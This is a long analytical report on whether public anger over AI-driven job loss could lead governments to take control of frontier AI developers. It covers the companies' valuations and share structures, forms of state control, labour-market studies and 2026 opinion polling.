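# Public hostility to AI companies over job loss, and the possibility of government takeover

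## The companies, their owners and the ways a government can take control

Nationalisation means a government taking ownership of a company, with or without the owners' consent and with or without payment. In the twentieth century governments mostly nationalised railways, mines, banks and oil companies. People now discuss nationalising frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI firm xAI. These companies expect their products to do much of the work people now do for a living, and a good part of the public distrusts them.

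Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure, the extreme case, is unlikely in most democracies, and argues that nationalisation usually starts smaller, with shareholdings, subsidies, government purchasing, export controls and vetoes on security grounds. By that wide definition, it has already begun. A fair amount of the disagreement over whether governments are nationalising AI is about what the word means. The process Kalash describes is usually called soft nationalisation, meaning growing government control through contracts, orders, vetoes and small shareholdings, without full ownership. It can affect a company's owners very differently from a purchase or a seizure.

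### What the companies are worth

In March 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Its next round opened in November at $1.25 trillion, after the company had hoped for $1.4 trillion but found investors more cautious, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the $1.25 trillion figure on television. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) notes that this figure excludes the new cash, so the 47% rise since March is approximate. Investors agreed to this price for less than 1% of the company, and it has not been tested on a public market because OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing.

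Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, when investors bought them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, the shares touched $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 within a week and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, which made the company worth about $1.63 trillion.

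Valuations of Anthropic can look inconsistent because they are based on different share counts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that at the $83 offer price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted". The fully diluted value adds the shares that would be created if employees used their stock options (rights to buy at a fixed price), if promised shares were issued, and if lenders swapped their notes for stock. CNA's $1.63 trillion matches the narrower count, and the same share price implies roughly $2.2 trillion fully diluted. The difference would matter in a takeover because a government would have to decide what to do about claims on shares that have not yet been issued.

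The other developers' valuations cover far more than AI. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its listing price in June 2026, including its rockets and satellites. Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth $3.49 trillion on 16 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and that figure includes search and advertising as well as the Gemini models. A government that wanted only Google's AI work would first have to separate it from the rest of the company, a problem that does not arise with OpenAI or Anthropic.

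### Who owns them and who votes

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, both rent computing capacity to the company and sell AI models that compete with its own. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon could reach 23.6% by converting all its notes into shares, but a cap on its stake prevents that for now. The seven co-founders together own about 10%, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026). A Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds about 5%, and is one of several schemes by which AI companies propose to share their gains with the public. Investors who bought in the November offering hold about 8%. Most of the rest belongs to staff, earlier investors and suppliers who bought stock alongside the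 offering.

Votes follow a different pattern. The company has five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe between them:

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
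| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners, the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

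The general shareholder vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' single share decides that vote. The trust fills the other four. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the listing, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the sitting trustees choose new ones. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. The AI newsletter thezvi reports from the company's filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders' votes "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any matter.

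OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. It began as a nonprofit, and when it reorganised its commercial arm in October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, which does not depend on the size of its stake. According to The American Bazaar, the Foundation then held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former staff with other investors 47%. Those percentages have since shrunk. Early in 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion after that round, which suggests it holds a little more than a fifth of the company.

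Gulf investors have also put money into American AI companies. MGX of Abu Dhabi took part in OpenAI's November funding round, and Humain, an AI company that the Saudi state set up, invested $3 billion in xAI in February, a stake due to convert into SpaceX shares. A government can therefore already own part of an American frontier developer by investing in it, with no more say than other investors with similar stakes.

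### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

A company's owners usually have both a claim on its profits and a say in how it is run. At the frontier developers, the two are almost completely separate. Amazon has a claim on Anthropic's profits worth well over $100 billion but no vote. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and owns none of it, while Greg Brockman, a co-founder who works with him, has a stake that investors valued at nearly $30 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

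A large customer or supplier can also influence a company's choices through contracts, without owning shares, and a government could be a very large customer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the big cloud companies' marketplaces. Some suppliers can withhold financing until Anthropic passes agreed milestones. Zinner notes that having such rights does not prove anyone has used them to pressure the company.

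A government could therefore acquire a claim on profits without control, or control without a claim on profits. If the US Treasury bought every Class A share of Anthropic on the open market, it would spend a fortune and still hold only 49.9% of the votes. If Congress instead passed a law transferring just two shares, the founders' Class F and the trust's Class T, to the government, officials could fill all seven board seats. Investors would keep their legal claims on profits, but they might earn less because a government-appointed board might have other aims. The two transferred shares carry no right to profits, so it is hard to say what a fair price for them would be.

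### Five steps of state control

The ways a government can act on a company run roughly from rules that apply to everybody up to owning the whole business.

| Step | Control | Profit | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Managers decide, within general rules | Owners keep it, less the cost of compliance | Unchanged |
| Orders and restrictions | Managers decide, except on the points the government dictates | Owners keep it, though sales may fall or rise | Unchanged |
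| Minority public stake | Little changes unless the stake carries votes or a veto | The public receives its percentage | A government or public fund holds some of the shares |
| Conservatorship or rescue | Officials or their appointees decide | The government usually comes first, old owners afterwards | Old shares survive, often alongside new government ones |
| Full ownership | The government decides | The government keeps it | Old owners have at most a claim to payment |

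Regulation applies equally to all companies of the same kind, and courts and independent agencies enforce it. For example, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe damages without being at fault. Such a rule can cost owners a lot of money without changing who owns the company.

Orders and restrictions apply to a particular company, product or customer. Examples include export controls, security vetoes and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US president give government orders priority and direct some industrial supply. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon also belongs in this category. Kalash notes that Washington has experimented with taking a share of the revenue from strategic chip exports. This arrangement, which gives the government income from a company it does not own, fits the table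 badly but more or less belongs here too.

A minority stake makes the public a part-owner. The US government has one in Intel, the chipmaker, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed handing over a 5% stake, worth about $62 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI issued new shares for this, its other shareholders would be diluted, so an investor with 10% would end up with 9.5%. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. That would no longer be a minority stake, although at Anthropic half the shares would not carry half the votes unless the law also rewrote the charter.

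Kalash would like any such stake to be small and passive, held by a separate fund, with its votes capped or suspended, because a government that profits from a company may hesitate to investigate it, and companies may offer shares for that reason. This concern seems right as far as it goes, but the proposal also shows that state control does not rise evenly from one step to the next. A passive 5% stake gives the state less control than one binding order does, and the steps mostly increase the owners' exposure.

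Conservatorship normally starts with a company in trouble. The government takes over running the company, and shareholders keep their shares but lose their say. The US government did this in 2008 to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose shares continued to trade. The law it used covered housing finance, so doing the same to an AI developer would probably require a new law or the owners' consent. A government can also arrange a looser rescue, in which it gives a company public money in return for shares or agreed conditions.

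Anthropic looks unlikely to need a government rescue for a while. It has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, but only about $71 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale brought in another $117 billion. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it depends on investors to keep covering its losses. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Kalash proposes ruling out automatic rescues in advance, so that taxpayers do not absorb the losses after private investors have taken the gains. Governments have found such promises hard to keep when a large company is failing.

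When a government takes full ownership of a company, the previous owners lose their entire stake. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. At early December prices, paying market value for Anthropic alone would cost roughly $1.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion, which is one reason to expect governments to seriously consider cheaper steps.

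### From lost jobs to state control

Anger about lost work could push a government up these steps only if several things happen in turn. Has AI displaced many workers so far, or do people mostly expect it to? Do those who lose work, or fear losing it, blame the developers, or their own employers, foreign competition or the government? If they blame the developers, does that change how they vote and what lawmakers propose? When lawmakers do act, which of the five steps do they take, and would job losses ever lead them to the last one without a war or a bankruptcy? If a government did take over a company, what would the owners get, how much should the share price already reflect that risk, and what would happen to the shares that employees have earned or are still waiting for?

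## How many jobs AI has displaced so far

As far as economists can tell, AI has displaced fairly few workers. They have found no fall in total American employment that they can attribute to it. But they have found a growing shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties in the occupations where AI is most useful, mainly because companies now hire fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of that shortage AI caused, partly because they define displacement differently.

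### How automation can leave employment unchanged

Economists often approach the question through Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 framework, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. As *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises it, automation pushes employment in both directions. Machines lower the demand for labour by taking over some tasks, but they also raise output, and new tasks appear in which people still have the advantage.

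Suppose a translation company employs 100 people, of whom 30 write first drafts and 70 edit the drafts and deal with customers. Software then starts writing the drafts at almost no cost, and the 30 drafting jobs disappear. The company's wage bill falls by 30%, so it cuts its prices, and customers order 20% more text. The extra text needs 20% more editing and customer work, which takes 84 people instead of 70. The company also starts selling a new service, such as live subtitles checked by a person, and hires 16 people for it, which brings employment back to 100.

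With slightly different numbers, the company would not return to 100 workers. Without the subtitles it would have 84, and if customers had also ordered only 5% more text, it would have about 74. To get back to 100 without any new service, orders would have to rise by 43%. Even when the total recovers, 30 people have lost their jobs, and the new jobs may go to other people. A count of dismissals could therefore correctly show 30 losses while a count of jobs correctly showed none.

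Automation has hurt workers on balance before. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

AI can also displace workers without anyone being dismissed. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% as much as a human worker, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, partly through layoffs. When AI cost the same as a person, firms had no savings to expand with. They dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because AI filled vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. A simulation cannot show how big the effect is in the real economy, but something like the second case appears in American payroll records on a much smaller scale.

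### The shortfall among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymised records from ADP, a company that handles the pay of more than 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks, whether or not employers use one. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed, according to *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), a set of slides for the California Senate.

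Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and only slightly less, about 4%, in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

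This is a large effect on a small group. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups held about 57% of the age group's jobs, and the age group held about 7.4% of all jobs, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study monthly. If AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, it has reduced the number of jobs in the sample by a little under 1%.

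Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Few of the people affected can therefore know that AI was the cause, because a graduate whose applications fail cannot tell which vacancies would have existed without it. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that one in three employers in a June 2026 survey by GMAC, which runs a business-school entrance exam, said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring.

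To connect the gap to AI more directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches requests to Claude with the tasks of each occupation. The index separates automation, where the user hands over the task, from augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. Jobs for young workers declined where automation was common. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 points less growth in jobs for people aged 22 to 25, and the effect shrank with age. Where augmentation was common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is decent evidence that AI is involved. However, the index covers only one company's users and relies on Claude to classify their requests.

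The study's weakest point is education. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The number in brackets is the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
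| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

None of the estimates that account for education reaches about twice its standard error, the usual threshold for treating an estimate as different from zero. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring for some unrelated reason would look like an effect of AI. Alternatively, AI may reduce hiring because it can do what a degree teaches, in which case holding education constant removes a real effect of AI. The authors cannot tell which explanation is true, but they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first.

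The timing also makes it hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release, according to the Miami Herald. In the payroll data, exposed and unexposed occupations diverged during the pandemic, but had roughly returned to their earlier relative positions by November 2022. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier falls probably had other causes. The gap is also larger in ADP's records, which lean towards big firms, than in national surveys. AI probably explains part of the 19%, and more of what happened after 2024 than before, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

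### Studies that find little or no effect

Unlike the American researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) knew who used AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed Danish workers and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. An early round in late 2023 and 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They then compared changes in pay and hours among people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported benefits, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. Two years after launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for heavy users and for early-career jobs.

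The Danish early-career result may be compatible with the American one, though the two seem to conflict. The Danish estimates stop about two years after launch, roughly when the American decline becomes statistically significant. Denmark may also differ from the United States. And comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any harm that falls equally on both, as would happen if employers expected AI to do junior work and hired less across the whole occupation.

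The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations in the American economy, on the reasoning that large-scale automation would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first results, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and showed broad stability. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved, and that unemployed people did not increasingly come from exposed jobs. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a June 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and employment, and that the mix was changing much as it did when computers and the internet spread. These results are good evidence against mass displacement but poor evidence about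 young workers, because a loss of under 1% of jobs in one age group would hardly alter the national shares.

Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the results of a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published in December 2026 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of the firms using AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, while 12% of firms not using AI had made cuts. Among the AI-using firms that cut staff, 9% said AI played an important part and 24% a minor one, so under 4% of all AI-using firms attributed cuts even partly to AI. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, which could explain some of the hiring. The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so an employer cutting 10,000 jobs weighs the same as one cutting ten.

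Official figures reported in Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) show that employment in 18 occupations the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. These occupations have about 10 million jobs, and would have had about 100,000 more if they had kept pace. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else affecting these occupations, which include secretaries and customer service staff.

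The European Central Bank and the OECD put most of the trouble young workers are having down to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch of skills rather than to AI, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The paper also reports that American employers planned in spring 2026 to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, after planning the previous autumn to hire 2.4% fewer.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

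Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the layoffs American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and 142,393 in the year through November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The year's figure is about a fifth of all cuts announced in 2026. Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, so AI's share has grown.

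Employers can attribute layoffs to AI when the real reason is something else. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reported that at the end of 2025 investors were marking down the shares of companies that announced layoffs. Executives therefore have a motive to present cuts as technological progress rather than a response to weak sales, though it is hard to know how often they do. The number of cuts that employers attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI did not get worse over the summer, so the swings must come from a few large announcements or from changes in what employers choose to say.

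Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, without AI taking over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. The cuts are spreading beyond technology companies. In November the companies linking layoffs to AI included the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

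The label can also understate AI's part, because it covers only announced layoffs. It misses hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, and the payroll study suggests that these account for most of the effect. Goldman Sachs economists found in late 2025 that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others (Fortune, 2025).

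### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Goldman's own tally of layoffs attributed to AI reached 208,000 for the period from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. For comparison, 181,000 Americans filed a first claim for unemployment benefits in a single week at the end of November, the lowest weekly figure since 1969.

Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than it would have if it had followed the wider construction trend since 2022. The difference of 111,000 between this figure and the total of announced job losses is not a reliable estimate of the jobs AI has created, because the two figures measure different things over different periods. The total of announced losses leaves out all unfilled vacancies, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.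 A dismissed graphic designer also would not usually be able to take a job as an electrician.

Goldman Sachs estimates AI's net effect on jobs with a model that combines how far AI can replace the people in an occupation with how far it can help them. Early in 2026 it estimated that AI was removing about 25,000 jobs a month from US payroll growth by replacing workers and adding about 9,000 by helping them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month, or 192,000 a year, had raised the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* adds that the true loss was probably smaller, because the model does not fully capture hiring for data centres. By June the estimated net loss had fallen to 11,000 a month, mostly because of construction.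 Like any estimate based on exposure to AI, it will attribute to AI some losses that exposed industries would have suffered anyway.

Goldman's strongest evidence of job losses from AI is in particular industries. Call centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. The effect across the whole workforce is slight. In the United States, France and Canada, headcount in an occupation with 10% exposure to AI grew about 0.1 percentage points less each year, and for American entry-level workers it grew over 0.2 points less.

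People who lose jobs exposed to AI seem to have a harder time finding work than other laid-off workers. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The official survey data did not record whether AI was responsible, so the bank scored each case by the occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position. It treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. From 2025 on, this group searched about a month longer than others and was about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. For layoffs before 2023 the groups did not differ significantly, as expected if the score does pick up AI's effect. But the bank chose the 30% cut-off itself, and the method cannot be used to estimate how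 many workers AI has displaced.

### Unemployment and labour's share of income

The American unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government cut its payroll figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Hiring is weak, but employers are not laying off many people. Young people are worse off. In June, unemployment was 8.3% for Generation Z, about twice the national rate, and 5.6% for college graduates aged 22 to 27. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it counts graduates as employed if they work in a café because the office jobs have gone.

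AI could also shrink labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, without reducing the number of jobs. In America, that share was below half in 2026. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites research from 2014 that documented a worldwide decline in labour's share since the early 1980s, long before generative AI, so AI can at most have added to it. The share can fall without job losses or wage cuts if profits grow faster than pay. Still, if AI companies and their suppliers earn very large profits from work that people used to do, labour's share should fall, even if unemployment stays low.

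### What economists expect

Goldman's economists expect AI to displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, up from their earlier estimate of 6% to 7%. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) stresses that this forecast counts everyone who has to leave their present position, including the many who would find another. Acemoglu puts net losses at "less than, say, 2-4%" over the next five years. The two forecasts are hard to compare because Acemoglu's counts only lost jobs that no new ones replace.

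If AI displaced 15 million people evenly over ten years, that would be 125,000 a month, about ten times the roughly 13,000 monthly layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2026. Goldman does not expect the losses to be even, and its economists warned in October that a recession could speed them up, because companies with falling sales look harder for ways to save on labour, and earlier waves of automation displaced more people during downturns.

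## What people say about AI and the companies that make it

Americans expect AI to destroy far more jobs than economists have so far been able to count. Many also dislike the technology, about half fear for jobs in their own household, and more than half distrust the companies. A person can hold any of these four attitudes without the others, though news reports tend to treat them as a single backlash. A retired teacher may fear that AI will hurt her grandchildren's prospects without fearing for her own income or having any opinion of OpenAI. Distrust of the companies probably matters most for the chance of a government takeover, and it has changed less since 2024 than the other three attitudes.

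### Dislike of the technology

The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of answers. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

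That flat total hides a change in who is worried. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

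Concern has risen 16 points in two years among people under 30 and fallen 12 points in three years among people aged 50 to 64, though the fall gets much less attention. The margin of error for one age group in a survey this size is about five points or less, so chance is unlikely to explain either change.

Other pollsters found that opinion of AI improved until 2025 and then worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) shows a similar pattern. In June 2023, 35% of voters said programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 34% said they were bad. The split was 48% to 28% in July 2025 and 41% to 40% that December. Comparing 2026 only with 2025 therefore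 overstates how sharply the public has turned against AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) makes that kind of comparison, using a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

Most of the single polls from 2026 are negative too:

- In October, 57% of 2,545 adults told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that AI was bad for society.
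- In a poll of 1,000 registered voters for NBC News, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, and 57% thought its costs outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026).
- In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade and 42% expected it to be bad.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Blue Rose Research (2026), which asked 6,594 people in March whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development" of AI. It found 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, with adults under 35 the most optimistic age group. Two months later, an Economist/YouGov poll found 25% optimistic and 51% pessimistic about AI's effects on society, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two firms use different panels,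 but the wording probably matters too, because a person can expect AI to develop well and still expect it to harm society.

Answers about the speed of AI development vary much less. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew got 63% for "too quickly" in February, Blue Rose 57% for "too fast" in March and YouGov 71% in May. In September, 63% of 1,500 registered voters favoured a pause in AI development in a Wall Street Journal poll, according to Bolt (2026), in *New Wall Street Journal Poll Should Terrify Anyone Who Still Believes in*. Very few want to stop it altogether. Most people think America must develop AI faster than China, and so prefer slowing it down to stopping it,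 according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults in the same month.

Opinion varies somewhat by party and income. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 54% viewed AI unfavourably, including 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents, but 53% of Republicans and 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed it favourably.

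Americans also seem more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). The US government, which is best placed to take over the leading developers, therefore answers to a comparatively worried public.

### Fear for jobs in general

Every pollster that asks about the number of jobs finds a large majority expecting losses. Pew found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Gallup asked about the next ten years and got 79%, up from 73% in 2025. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May without setting a time limit, and 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. Gallup's figure was higher than Pew's even though it asked about a shorter period, so the differences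 between pollsters probably come from the samples and the answers on offer. For example, Pew lets people say they are not sure, and 14% did.

Young adults have changed their minds the most. In Gallup's polling, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who expect more fell from 14% to 5%. This is also the age group for which the payroll records show a shortage of jobs.

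People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about its effect on the economy. Axios and CivicScience polled more than 7,300 adults in October for a new monthly index. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that positive answers about AI and economic growth outnumbered negative ones by 10 points, while negative answers about job creation led by 30.4 points. The index, which combines these two questions with four others, was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap was smaller in an April poll by Fox News (2026). Voters thought by 56% to 21% that AI hurt job creation, and by 42% to 27% that it hurt the national economy.

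About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce from AI, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents did not have to give anything up to call a goal important, though.

People also worry about AI for reasons other than jobs. In a poll that RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that most voters opposed data centres in June, even though more of them were using AI regularly. Some of the anger at AI that lawmakers hear is therefore about electricity bills.

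### Fear for one's own job

People worry less about their own jobs than about job losses in general. The highest figure for personal worry comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). Because the question covers the whole household, a retired couple could answer yes if they were worried about an adult son living with them. The worry was about equally common across ages and education levels, but 61% of Democrats shared it, compared with 47% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear.

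In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults how much anxiety they felt about AI in six areas of life. For employment and job security, 19% felt a great deal of anxiety, the lowest figure of the six, compared with 33% for privacy. Retired people lower the average slightly, but even among those aged 18 to 29 the figure was 20%. In CBS's September poll, more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, though they also tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

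In a May survey on AI and the workforce by the Milken Institute and the Harris Poll, 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers, according to Fortune (2026).

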